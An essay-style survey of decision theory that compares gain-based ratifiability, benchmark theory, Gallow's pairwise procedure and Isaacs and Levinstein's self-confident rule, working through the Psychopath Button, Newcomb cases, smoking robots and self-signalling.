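Both of Paul's options fail the test of ratifiability and both of the options in Treutlein's smoking case pass it, so the test doesn't tell either agent which to choose. Several philosophers have suggested asking by how much each act passes or fails. The agent supposes that she has chosen A, updates her credences on that, and works out how much better A would be than the alternative B:

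G(A, B) = Σ_K P(K | A) · [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

We can call this the gain from A. She works out the gain from B the same way, using P(K | B), and chooses the act with the larger gain. An act is ratifiable if its gain over every alternative is at least zero.

Using the earlier figures for the Psychopath Button, Paul's gain is −89 from pressing and −8.9 from refraining, so he should refrain. He doesn't need to reach an equilibrium first, and his initial credence that he would press doesn't matter.

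The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) independently arrived at an equivalent rule, and the discussion of his post includes a simple case for it. Box A contains $60 if a predictor expected you to take B and $10 otherwise. Box B contains $50 if the predictor expected you to take A and nothing otherwise. Neither choice is ratifiable. If A contained $10 less in each case, the boxes would be on a par, so the extra $10 seems to make A the better choice. With a perfect predictor, the gains are −40 for A and −60 for B, so the rule also favors A.

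The rule doesn't support all of Egan's verdicts. With Joyce's percentages for the Murder Lesion, Mary's gain is −5 from shooting and −7.5 from refraining, so under the rule she should shoot.

### Two kinds of good news

An act can be good news because it suggests that the world is already good, or because it suggests that the act will make the world better than the alternative would. Gallow argues in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* that EDT goes wrong by counting both kinds of news and CDT by ignoring both. An agent has reason to prefer one act to another based on how much each would improve on what the world has already provided, but not based on what it has provided, since that is outside her control.

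In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but never evidence that taking one box would leave the agent richer than taking both would. The gain from taking one box is −1,000 and the gain from taking both is +1,000, however accurate the predictor is. More generally, the rule agrees with CDT in any choice between two acts if one is better in every state or if the acts provide no evidence about the states.

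Gallow's main complaint about CDT is that people who follow it change their minds in predictable ways. Before he decides, Paul can know that deciding to press would be evidence that the button will kill him, and Gallow thinks Paul should use this evidence from the start.

Gallow also objects that CDT makes the right choice depend on what the agent expects to do. Suppose your fairy godmother has left you a cake worth 10 in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted you would visit. The cake is 90% likely to be in Damascus if you go there, but only 60% likely to be in Aleppo if you go there. If you go to Damascus, your expected gain over going to Aleppo is 9 − 1 = 8. If you go to Aleppo, your expected gain over going to Damascus is only 6 − 4 = 2, so you should go to Damascus. But under CDT you should go to Aleppo if you start out more than 80% confident that you will.

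A defender of CDT can reply that the agent has no control over how much an act would improve things, either. Paul can't make the button safe, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem can't put money in the box. The defender can then ask why news about the button should count if news about the money doesn't.

By the earlier figures, the gain for the man in the cinema is 8 from going for popcorn and just under 10 from staying, so he correctly stays. But suppose he likes popcorn more, and finding some would be worth 20. The gain from going is then 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, so he should go, although he is 99% sure that the vendor has sold out. His going is evidence about how much good going would do, so Gallow's distinction doesn't exclude it.

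Ruth has a similar problem before she notices her inclination. Buying the retreat has a gain of about 5.4 and staying at home a gain of about 3.5, so under the rule she should buy. But her conditional credences describe people whose inclinations influence whether they buy. If everyone in her position followed the rule, they would all buy, with or without the inclination. Buying would then reveal nothing about them and would be worth −1 on average. Ruth needs to know how informative her choice would be if she followed the rule, and it would be better still to look for the inclination first.

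### Wedgwood's benchmark theory

Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* defends a rule that gives the same advice in two-option cases. The title refers to a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes that his troubles had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people only have to decide what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood interprets this "time" as the state, meaning everything the agent can't affect. She may naturally wish for a better state, but to choose well she only needs to know how her options compare within the one she is in.

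Wedgwood defends the use of conditional probabilities by comparing choice with belief. Someone could have excellent evidence that "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" is true of her. But she would be irrational to believe it, because believing it would make it false. Wedgwood concludes that she should consider how probable a proposition is supposing that she believes it, and likewise how good an act is likely to be supposing that she chooses it.

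His benchmark theory sets a standard b(K) for each state and scores an act by how far it is expected to exceed that standard:

score(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) · [u(A, K) − b(K)]

With two options, Wedgwood puts the benchmark halfway between their values. Each act's score is then half its gain, so his theory agrees with Gallow's rule.

Benchmark theory and EDT disagree about one of Wedgwood's examples. An almost perfect predictor has filled two boxes. If it expected you to take the left one, it put $100 in the left and $120 in the right. If it expected you to take the right one, it put $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right. EDT recommends the right box, because people who take it get $500 and people who take the left get $100. Benchmark theory recommends the left box, because its gain is −20 and the right box's is −500. Wedgwood thinks that taking the right box would be managing the news, but he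 reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

### The smoking robots again

The word "gain" comes from Demski, who proposed this rule for two-option choices in the discussion below *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. The rule was a first attempt to get both the original case and Treutlein's case right.

Judging an act by the improvement it reveals works in the original case. For a smoke-loving robot, smoking is better by 10 whether or not the hunter destroys the robot, so the gain from smoking is +10 and the gain from abstaining is −10. Demski worried that the argument was circular, since smoking is evidence of being a smoke-lover only if smoke-lovers already tend to smoke. Any circularity makes no difference here, because the gains are the same whatever the robot's choice reveals.

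In Treutlein's case, the evidence does matter. If smoke-lovers smoke on purpose, a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so the gain from smoking is about +10. Demski at first thought that the gain from abstaining was 0. But Treutlein pointed out that a robot that abstains may not be a smoke-lover, and then it has avoided an outcome it scores at −90. Let P be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it abstains. For a smoke-lover,

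G(abstain, smoke) = 0 − [10P − 90(1 − P)] = 90 − 100P

The gain from abstaining is larger than 10 whenever P is below 0.8. In a fifty-fifty population, P can't be above 0.5 if smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others, so the gain is at least 40. The smoke-lover so abstains and misses the 10 it could have had. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than expected.

The rule can even do worse than CDT. Suppose 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, which is enough for all the smoke-lovers to smoke under CDT. If they all smoked under the gain rule, abstaining would show that a robot wasn't a smoke-lover. The gain from abstaining would then be about 90, so some smoke-lovers would abstain. Ignoring exploration, the two gains are equal when, out of every 100 robots, 75 smoke-lovers smoke and the other 20 abstain along with the 5 non-smoke-lovers. P is then 20/25, or 0.8. About a fifth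 of the smoke-lovers miss a benefit they would get under either CDT or EDT.

The trouble comes from scoring by actual values. A smoke-lover scores smoking at −90 and counts abstaining as a way to avoid that loss and be spared, although the hunter never spares a smoke-lover. Averaging over possible values wouldn't help, because every robot in a fifty-fifty population would then abstain.

Anyone who agrees with Diffractor that a good man should leave the magic sword alone may think the rule gives the right advice here, but it isn't the advice Demski designed the rule to give. Benchmark theory and Gallow's rule give the same advice, since they make the same comparison between two acts.

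The rule does avoid one mistake from the previous section, where a smoke-lover that assigned −1,000 to being a smoke-lover abstained so as not to find out. The gain formula subtracts the 1,000 from both acts in every state where the robot is a smoke-lover, so it cancels out:

[u(A, K) − 1,000] − [u(B, K) − 1,000] = u(A, K) − u(B, K)

The robot still abstains in Treutlein's case, but not because it dislikes being a smoke-lover. The same cancellation applies to any satisfaction or regret that depends only on what the agent's values already are. Evidence that Ruth values solitude can count in favour of the retreat, because the retreat does more for someone who values solitude. But wanting to be a person who values solitude gives her no reason to buy the retreat, since buying it doesn't make her one.

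### Can the comparisons form a cycle?

With three or more options, comparing them in pairs can produce intransitive preferences. Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012) argues that if the intuition behind cases like Paul's is right, transitivity must fail in another case. Ahmed considers that unacceptable and concludes that we should keep CDT and reject the intuition.

Ahmed's second button, which has a fee of 1, shows how a cycle can arise. If Paul's credence that he is one stays at 0.01 whether he presses the paid button or does nothing, the pairwise comparisons are as follows.

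| Preferred option | Its gain | Alternative | Its gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −8.9 | Egan's button | −89 | 80.1 |
| Paid button | +7.9 | Do nothing | −7.9 | 15.8 |
| Egan's button | +1 | Paid button | −1 | 2 |

Paul prefers doing nothing to Egan's button, Egan's button to the paid one, and the paid one to doing nothing. David Barnett, who calls his version of the rule "graded ratifiability", would let all three preferences stand. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, and probably impossible, so he treats each comparison as a reason that a stronger one can override. Write the margin as N(A, B) = G(A, B) − G(B, A). His full rule is:

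1. For every pair of acts, list a preference for A over B if N(A, B) is above 0, and indifference if it is 0.
2. Order the list from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Work down the list and strike out any entry that would complete a cycle with the entries kept above it.
4. Combine the remaining entries. If A is better than B and B is better than or equal to C, then A is better than C, and likewise if A equals B and B is better than C. Acts that are each equal to a third are equal to each other.
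5. If some margins are equal, repeat the procedure for every order of the tied entries that a single ranking of the acts could justify. An act is permissible if it comes top, or joint top, at least once.

The agent ranks the other acts by removing the permissible ones and repeating the procedure. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting system that Nicolaus Tideman designed.

In Paul's case, the smallest margin is 2, so he strikes out the preference for Egan's button over the paid one. He then ranks the paid button first, doing nothing second and Egan's button last. This is odd, because Egan's button does the same thing for free and is better by 1 whether or not Paul is a psychopath.

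Gallow accepts such results and defends them with a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects you not to point to. She is always right if you point with your left hand, but no better than chance if you pay a small fee to point with your right. Whichever box you choose, pointing to it with your left hand would save you the fee. Gallow thinks you should pay anyway, because if you use your left hand, you can be sure the other box would have been much better. Every option is worse than some alternative, so Gallow doesn't count that as a reason to reject any of them.

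Paul could likewise say that, having pressed the paid button, he expects to have missed out on only 1, whereas if he had pressed Egan's he would expect to have lost 89. But the fee buys him only better news about himself, since it doesn't affect whether he is a psychopath or what the button does. This makes Gallow's rule harder to distinguish from the news management that Gallow objects to in EDT.

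Wedgwood avoids cycles by comparing all the options with a single benchmark in each state, so that each option gets one score. But adding an option can move the benchmark and reverse the ranking of two others, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wedgwood answers that choosing among three options is a different decision from choosing between two of them, and that nobody faces both at once. CDT may need a similar defence. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a decision in which CDT also appears to violate the principle, but argues that the violation disappears once we understand when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

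Wedgwood still has to decide which options count toward the benchmark. If he averaged over everything an agent could physically do, including giving all her money to a politician she despises, the absurd options could reverse his advice about the left and right boxes. He therefore suggests leaving out options she is almost certain she won't choose, and any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But then the right choice can again depend on what she expects to do, and someone as unsure of her values as Ruth may not know which options she would never choose.

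Wedgwood gives an example with three boxes in which the pairwise comparisons form a cycle:

| Box | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three boxes are available, EDT recommends A, which has an expected value of $810. Under the simpler of Wedgwood's two proposals for setting the benchmark, the agent first excludes A, because C is just as good in state 1 and better in state 2, and then chooses B over C. Under Gallow's procedure, the margins are 1,220 for A over B, 900 for C over A and 200 for B over C, so she drops the comparison with the smallest margin, B over C, and chooses C. But choosing C makes it 90% likely that C is empty and B contains $2,000, so it is hard to accept that this choice is the best way to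 improve the situation.

*Tournament Decision Theory* argues that the approach is promising for two options but that attempts to extend it to more than two seem bound to fail. It instead proposes a tournament in which each option competes against every other, with the winner determined by the overall results. But counting victories wouldn't settle the three-box case, because each box wins one contest and loses one.

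## Can a decision rule use values that the agent has but cannot identify?

To apply the ratifiability test or the gain rule, an agent supposes that she has chosen an act and works out what her choice would show about her values. But her values already enter the calculation through u, whether or not she can identify them. Isaacs and Levinstein think that a decision rule can also treat these values as evidence, even if the agent doesn't know what they are. They published this proposal in *Mind* in 2024 and intend it as an improvement on both CDT and EDT.

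### Bets that Jane cannot win

An agent's "decision situation" consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. Isaacs and Levinstein use two bets to show what can go wrong when she is unsure what hers is.

Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. The expected value is 50 cents, so she accepts, and then it rains. Jane was unlucky, but there was nothing wrong with her choice. Someone with the same credences, utilities and options could have won.

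Now suppose that Jane is only 50% confident that her credence in rain is 1/2. A new bet costs her $1 if her credence is 1/2 and pays her $2 if it is anything else. The expected value is again 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents, so under both CDT and EDT she should accept. But nobody in her decision situation could win this bet, because having a credence of 1/2 is part of being in that situation.

Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent would turn the bet down. They propose Anti-Futility, the principle that in a choice between A and B, a rational agent will not choose A if, given her actual decision situation, A is bound to turn out worse than B. This is more demanding than the familiar rule against choosing an act that is worse in every state. Accepting the bet is worse in every state in which Jane has the credences she really has, but not in every state she considers possible.

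Perhaps Jane is just ignorant, and ignorant people sometimes make bets they can't win. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, defends people like Jane against Soshichi Uchii's older argument that rational agents must know their own credences because otherwise they will accept bets they are sure to lose. Roush compares such a bet to one on a coin that has already landed heads but is still covered. Someone who bets on tails can no longer win, but we wouldn't call her irrational, since for all she knows the coin landed tails. Jane's credence is also a settled fact that she can't see. If we consider only the possibilities in which it is 1/2, we treat what she is betting on as if it couldn't have been otherwise.

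This defends Jane's beliefs well, but Isaacs and Levinstein object to her decision rule, not her beliefs. Every decision rule takes the agent's credences as an input, but none takes the hidden face of a covered coin. A rule could therefore recommend against Jane's bet without any additional information.

### The self-confident rule

Let D be the true description of the agent's decision situation. Self-confident CDT replaces her credence in each state with her credence in that state given D:

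U*(A) = Σ_K P(K | D) · u(A, K)

Self-confident EDT makes the same change by replacing P(S | A) with P(S | A and D). In either case, the agent acts as if she were certain of her decision situation, however unsure of it she is. This can't mislead her about that situation, because D is always true.

Jane's D includes the fact that her credence in rain is 1/2. Given D, she is certain to lose the bet about her credence, so accepting scores −1 and she declines. If her decision situation gives no information about the weather, she still accepts the bet about rain. More generally, suppose a bet pays $1 if some claim about a self-confident agent's decision situation is true. She will pay up to $1 for the bet if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

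Jane can choose this way without discovering D. She already has a credence in rain and a set of conditional credences, such as her credence that she will win the bet given that her credence in rain is 1/2. The rule uses her actual credence in rain to select which conditional credence to apply.

### Losing 25 cents whatever happens

Roush's comparison with the covered coin relies on Jane winning in some possibility. Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a pair of bets that cost her money in every possibility she considers.

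Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% confident of each. She then has these credences in the four possibilities:

| | Rain, credence is 0.6 | Rain, credence is 0.4 | Dry, credence is 0.6 | Dry, credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence in rain is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If her credence in rain is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone offers the agent two tickets for 25 cents each. The wet ticket pays $1 if both it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. The dry ticket pays $1 if both it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

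If her credence in rain is 0.6, she gives the wet ticket a 30% chance of paying and the dry ticket a 20% chance, so she buys only the wet ticket, which pays only if her credence is 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, the percentages are reversed and she buys only the dry ticket, which pays only if her credence is 0.6. She loses 25 cents in both cases, whatever the weather.

Under the self-confident rule, she buys the other ticket. If her credence in rain is 0.6, then given that fact, the wet ticket can't pay and the dry ticket has a 40% chance of paying. If her credence is 0.4, the wet ticket has a 40% chance of paying.

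| | Rain, credence is 0.6 | Rain, credence is 0.4 | Dry, credence is 0.6 | Dry, credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule: ticket bought | Wet | Dry | Wet | Dry |
| Result | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| Self-confident rule: ticket bought | Dry | Wet | Dry | Wet |
| Result | −25¢ | +75¢ | +75¢ | −25¢ |

Jane now wins in two of the four possibilities. She has an even chance of winning under either set of credences, so the self-confident rule gives her an expected profit of 25 cents.

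A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. This one is unusual because Jane's purchases depend on her credence, while a standard Dutch book contains the same bets in every possibility. But the seller doesn't need to know her credence, since he offers both tickets at the same price whatever it is. This makes the case stronger, because it avoids a doubt that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) raise in *Deference Done Better*. They doubt that an agent is irrational just because she would lose to someone whose prices changed with her credences.

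The tickets work against Jane because she doesn't trust her own opinions. If her credence in rain is 0.4, she thinks that rain would be only 40% likely even if her credence turned out to be 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein report more generally that an ordinary expected utility maximiser is open to such a book if, supposing that she estimates some quantity at x or more, she would still expect it to be less than x.

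Distrusting oneself is sometimes reasonable, which counts against avoiding the problem by requiring rational agents to trust themselves. Roush gives the example of people who sincerely deny being racist but favour some job applicants over equally qualified ones because of the names on their CVs. Someone who suspects she does this has a good reason to discount her own opinion of a candidate, even if she isn't sure what that opinion is. The self-confident rule lets her keep her doubts without accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. Given her actual decision situation, the bets she accepts have a combined expected value of at least zero, so in at least one possibility she doesn't lose money.

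### What Good's theorem supports

Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that ordinary expected utility maximisers should expect to do better under the self-confident rule. They rely on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Divide the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which, E, is true. If the agent's acts and the states are independent of each other, then

Σ_E P(E) · max_A U(A | E) ≥ max_A U(A)

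The right side is the expected utility of the act that looks best now. The left side is the utility she expects if she will choose whichever act is best given the true cell. People usually take the theorem to show that free information never has negative expected value. Ruth's search for an inclination was an example, since it was free and worth about 2.3 to her. But the theorem only compares two sets of credences as a basis for choosing, and it doesn't require anyone to learn anything.

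In Jane's bet about her own credence, accepting is worth 50 cents by her ordinary credences. If she instead used her credences given her true decision situation, she would have a 50% chance of accepting and winning $2 and a 50% chance of declining and losing nothing, which is worth $1 in expectation.

The theorem doesn't apply when acts and states are dependent, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT agents will then sometimes pay to avoid information, as in Newcomb's problem. If an EDT agent could look inside the opaque box before choosing, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. By the earlier figures, looking would be worth 11,000 to her and not looking 990,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 to keep the box shut.

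The same agent might refuse to become self-confident. If the predictor relied only on her credences, utilities and options, then once she conditioned on those, her choice would be no further evidence about the box. Self-confident EDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes, which is much worse than taking only one by the standards of ordinary EDT.

Isaacs and Levinstein reply that if EDT or CDT favors the unconditional credences, this only shows that the theory is irrational. An agent must expect her credences to be at least as accurate once they take a true fact into account, and Isaacs and Levinstein find it incredible that more accurate credences could be a worse basis for choosing. This is no longer a proof, because someone who would rather not look in the box already denies that more accurate credences always lead to better results. The argument will appeal more to causal decision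 theorists, who think she should take both boxes anyway.

Another gap remains even when acts and states are independent. Good's theorem concerns one fixed set of credences, but Jane is unsure which credences she has, and the self-confident rule uses whichever ones are really hers. Isaacs and Levinstein mention this problem in a footnote and cite Dorst and colleagues' work on deference.

A small example shows how the choice of rule can matter. Suppose Jane has either the red credences or the blue ones. On both, the probability of rain is 60% and each colour has an even chance of being hers. On the red credences, rain is 60% likely whichever set she has. On the blue credences, it is 80% likely if she has the red ones and 40% likely if she has the blue ones. If someone offers her an even-money bet on rain, she will accept under the ordinary rule with either set. Under the self-confident rule,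 she will decline if she has the blue credences, because she will then use the 40%. But if she has the red credences, she thinks rain is 60% likely even if her credences are blue, so she expects the self-confident rule to do worse, because it might make her decline a favourable bet.

Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent should be happy to let another set of credences make all her decisions if and only if, for every quantity and every number t, learning that those credences estimate the quantity to be at least t would make her own estimate at least t too. Red Jane fails this test because learning that the self-confident rule would use a low probability of rain doesn't lower her own. So Good's theorem supports self-confidence only for agents who would accept what their other possible selves would conclude about themselves.

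### Paul does not know whether he wants to press

Isaacs and Levinstein apply their rule to the Psychopath Button, a case in which pressing a button will kill all psychopaths, including Paul if he is one. In their version, Paul doesn't know whether he would rather kill all psychopaths or let them live. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, but thinks that anyone who wanted to kill them all would probably be one.

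They give no figures, but we can reuse the earlier ones. Suppose Paul does want the psychopaths dead, so that pressing is worth +10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. He is only 5% confident that he has this preference. He thinks that 90% of people who have it are psychopaths, and that nobody without it is. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045.

Under ordinary CDT, pressing scores 10 − 110 × 0.045 = 5.05, so Paul should press. He can't work this out, because he doesn't know that his utilities are the ones that favour pressing.

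Under self-confident CDT, he can reason by cases:

1. Suppose he would rather the psychopaths were dead. Given that preference, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9, and pressing scores 10 − 110 × 0.9 = −89. He shouldn't press.
2. Suppose he would rather they lived. Then pressing has nothing to offer him, and again he shouldn't press.

He therefore knows that he shouldn't press, even though he doesn't know which case he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein use this example to show that their rule is sometimes easier to follow than the standard ones, in reply to the complaint that it must be harder.

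Self-confident CDT differs from EDT because it uses the same credence of 0.9 to score both pressing and refraining, whereas EDT would use a different credence for each. It also differs from the deliberation that Joyce and Arntzenius describe, in which Paul's suspicion of himself faded as he leaned towards refraining. Here his suspicion comes from a preference he has whichever way he leans, so it remains when he decides to refrain, and he ends up with a clear reason not to press instead of a tie.

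But this works only if the preference itself, and not just acting on it, is evidence of psychopathy. Many people might wish there were no psychopaths, while only a psychopath would act on the wish. If Paul already knows that he has the wish and is still 99% confident that he isn't a psychopath, conditioning on his utilities doesn't change his confidence. Pressing scores 8.9 until he starts to expect that he will press, at which point the earlier instability returns.

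Isaacs and Levinstein accept that the case is underdescribed and that their verdict applies to one way of filling it in. They add that CDT "always prescribes pushing the button", so one version in which pressing is irrational would refute it. Joyce would deny that CDT always prescribes pushing, since he thinks that it doesn't tell Paul to act until he has used all his evidence. If Paul noticed that he was inclined to press, he would have some evidence about what he wanted.

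The rule can also make EDT easier to follow. Suppose Susan knows that she enjoys smoking, but not whether she prefers Camels to Marlboros. She is convinced that people with one of these preferences are especially likely to have the condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which preference she associates with it. Someone offers her a Camel. In fact, she prefers Camels and associates that preference with the condition, so accepting would be bad news and she should decline under ordinary EDT. But she can't work this out, because she doesn't know either fact about herself.

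Under self-confident EDT, Susan can tell that she should smoke. Given her actual decision situation, her preference between the brands already has a probability of 1, so smoking a Camel can't raise it and gives her no evidence about the condition. The tickle defence reaches the same conclusion but requires Susan to notice her desire, whereas here she only has to have it. Like the tickle defence, this approach won't help if a hidden cause influences her choice other than through her credences and preferences.

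### Three rules for the smoking robots

The smoking robots are a good test for the rule because it uses their values, which they don't know. In the original case, the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and no other robot. In Treutlein's version, smoking benefits a smoke-lover only if the hunter is going to destroy it. Suppose again that half the robots are smoke-lovers and that each robot initially gives itself an even chance of being one.

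Under self-confident CDT, each robot conditions on its own utility function. A smoke-lover therefore becomes certain that the hunter will destroy it, while any other robot becomes certain that the hunter will spare it. In the table, the score for smoking comes before each slash and the score for abstaining comes after it.

| Rule | Smoke-lover, original case | Other robot, original case | Smoke-lover, Treutlein's case | Other robot, Treutlein's case |
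|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, scoring by actual values | −40 / −50, smokes | −51 / −50, abstains | −40 / 0, abstains | −100 / 0, abstains |
| CDT, averaging over possible values | −45.5 / −50, smokes | −45.5 / −50, smokes | −45 / 0, abstains | −45 / 0, abstains |
| Self-confident CDT | −90 / −100, smokes | −1 / 0, abstains | 10 / 0, smokes | −100 / 0, abstains |

Only the self-confident rule gives every robot the best result it could have had. Self-confident EDT gives the same scores as self-confident CDT, because once a robot has conditioned on its utility function, it can't learn anything more about the hunter from its own actions.

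Treutlein objected that the robots multiply the probability of having one set of values by utilities from another. A self-confident robot can't do this, because it ignores every possibility in which it has different values. For the same reason, it never has to put a smoke-lover's and a non-smoke-lover's utilities on a common scale.

The rule also handles the smoke-lover that assigns −1,000 to being a smoke-lover. Demski found no good way to choose the credences that robot should use to compare its options in Treutlein's case. Under self-confident CDT, the robot's actual values determine these credences. Smoking scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 and abstaining scores −1,000, so the robot smokes.

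A robot of this design could follow the rule. Its epistemic module can calculate the probability of destruction given each utility function, and its decision module only has to use the probability that goes with the function it already uses. The epistemic module does not need to identify that function.

For the same reason, telling a self-confident smoke-lover that it is one would give it a true belief about itself but wouldn't change its choice to smoke.

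### Can a rule guide someone who lacks the facts?

The magic sword case makes the self-confident rule's advice seem less sensible. Under this rule, a good man who believes that most people are evil, and has no evidence about himself, should take the sword. He will benefit from it, but his beliefs imply that he will probably itch for the rest of his life.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a more extreme case. A self-confident agent will bet her life, for the chance to win a nickel, that her decision situation is exactly what it is. She may have almost no confidence that it is, so she will probably expect to die and be unable to explain why she took the bet. The rule seems not to meet a requirement they quote from the philosopher Frank Jackson, that a theory of choice should guide the agent by something present to her mind.

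Isaacs and Levinstein answer that no theory can fully satisfy Jackson once agents are unsure of themselves. Suppose someone is confident that it will rain but has no idea how confident she is. Under ordinary CDT, she should accept an even-money bet on rain, because her credence is above 1/2. But she isn't in a position to know that it is, so she can't be sure that CDT recommends the bet. They conclude that any agent in this position is something like a sleepwalker, and that she might as well take winning bets.

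This is a fair reply to anyone who insists that agents must always be able to identify the right choice. But the two kinds of sleepwalking don't seem equally bad. An ordinary expected utility maximiser can act sensibly by her credences while being unsure what they are. The woman who bets on rain, for example, thinks that it will rain, so the bet looks sensible to her even if she can't put a number on her credence. The woman who stakes her life for a nickel, however, thinks she is doing something terrible.

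The self-confident agent would be less bewildered if she knew that she followed the rule. She accepts a bet about her decision situation only when it will win, so if she finds herself reaching for the nickel, she can infer that she is safe. The man with the sword could likewise take his own willingness as a sign that he is good. This makes the act easier to understand once he has started, but it gives him no guidance while he is still deciding.

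Isaacs and Levinstein argue that traditional decision theory already depends on which acts are open to the agent, and that she may not know which ones are. In their example, John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up. His back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital. He thought picking up the money was one of his options, but it wasn't. A theory has to recommend something John can really do, and he can't hedge by bending part of the way down to pick up part of the money.

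Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, holds instead that options should contain no information that the agent is unsure of. John's option would then be closer to trying to pick up the money. Schwarz admits that this is hard to combine with the requirement that options be detailed enough to tell all the available acts apart, and he proposes a special class of "virtual" options to solve the problem. If that works, ignorance of one's options gives much less support to self-confidence, though agents could still be ignorant of their credences and utilities.

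A constructivist has a different worry, that the agents Isaacs and Levinstein describe couldn't exist. If Jane's credences are just whatever numbers best explain her bets, then someone who will bet on her own decision situation at any odds must be certain of it. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by adapting a representation theorem of Joyce's, which starts from two rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent prefers them and one by how likely she finds them. Jane's likelihood ranking can then treat other decision situations as possible even though her preferences treat them as impossible. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that strict constructivists, who want to derive everything from preferences, may not accept the separate likelihood ranking.

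### Hal the robot

Isaacs and Levinstein also ask us to imagine building a robot servant called Hal. We can't make Hal certain of his credences, utilities or options, but we can give him any decision rule we like. If we want him to choose well, we should make him self-confident, because he then gets the benefits of self-knowledge without having it. They infer that self-confidence would be good for our own decision-making too.

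The inference needs more support, because the best rule to build into an agent isn't always the rule it would be rational for the agent to follow. Suppose a predictor will read Hal's program before filling the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, we should program Hal to take only the opaque box, since this will cause the predictor to put a million dollars in it. But under CDT, it is still irrational for someone already standing in front of the boxes to leave the thousand dollars in the transparent one.

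A Hal who takes one box profits from what the predictor expected of him, and his choice itself costs him $1,000. A self-confident smoke-lover in Treutlein's case, by contrast, profits from smoking, and given the facts, no other act would have had better effects. A causal decision theorist therefore can't dismiss the smoke-lover's success as a reward for irrationality.

But an act may have the best effects and still be a poor choice given the agent's evidence. If someone stakes her savings on a horse she knows nothing about and the horse wins, we don't conclude that she chose rationally. Anyone who defends the self-confident rule as an account of rational choice needs to explain why it can use facts about the agent that she doesn't know, but not the fact of which horse will win.

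### Why one's values but not one's height?

Isaacs and Levinstein consider this problem in the form of "height-confidence". If an agent may act as though she were certain of her actual values, why may she not also act as though she were certain of her actual height, or of everything that is true?

They answer that every decision theory uses credences, utilities and available acts to select an act. The self-confident rule therefore needs only the standard inputs, whereas a height-confident rule would also need height. They see nothing wrong with adding it. If we could build an agent whose actions were sensitive to its height, making it height-confident might be a good idea. We have to decide which facts a decision rule can use before we can ask which rule is best.

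This distinction is clear for the robots, whose decision modules contain their utility functions but not the winner of a race. It is less clear for people. On the realist reading, a person's desires help cause her choices, so they are available in a way that the winner of a race isn't. But a desire for a cigarette could move Susan to smoke without selecting the right conditional credence about cancer. For her to be self-confident, some process in her would have to detect the strength of the desire and look up what it implied about her health, without her noticing. Isaacs and Levinstein show that such a rule is coherent, but that doesn't establish whether people can follow it.

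The line also limits what the rule can do for Ruth. In the original retreat example, whether a week alone would satisfy her is a fact about her that isn't part of her utility function, so the rule doesn't condition on it, any more than on her height. Her credence that she values solitude remains 0.2, and she should still stay at home unless she notices her inclination. If she instead values solitude for its own sake, she should already buy the retreat under ordinary CDT, so conditioning on her utilities adds nothing.

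## Is it rational to choose an act because of what it would show about oneself?

So far, Ruth has used evidence about her values to work out what an act would do for her. But she might also care about the evidence itself. Suppose she wants to think of herself as generous, and a neighbour asks her to give up a Saturday to help him move house. She may agree partly because refusing would make her feel mean. Self-signalling is choosing an act for the good news it gives about oneself, even though the act doesn't make that news true.

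### Bodner and Prelec's model

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a formal model of self-signalling in 1995. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, assume that people have dispositions, such as generosity or a weakness for alcohol, that influence their choices but that they can't discover by introspection. A person's choice can therefore tell her something about herself, and the news may please or upset her. She chooses the act x with the highest total utility:

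Total utility of x = u(x, θ°) + λ · Σ_θ V(θ) · [f(θ | x) − f(θ)]

Here θ° is her actual disposition, and u(x, θ°) is the ordinary satisfaction she would get from the outcome if she had no choice. Her credence that her disposition is θ is f(θ) before she chooses and f(θ | x) after she sees herself choose x. V(θ) is how much pleasure or pain she would feel if she learned for certain that her disposition was θ. The sum over every possible θ is the act's diagnostic utility, the satisfaction or distress she gets from what the act reveals about her. The number λ is the weight that diagnostic utility has in her choice.

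Like the smoking robots, she chooses according to values she can't identify. Her real disposition θ° affects the ordinary utility of each act, while her beliefs about θ° affect only the act's diagnostic utility.

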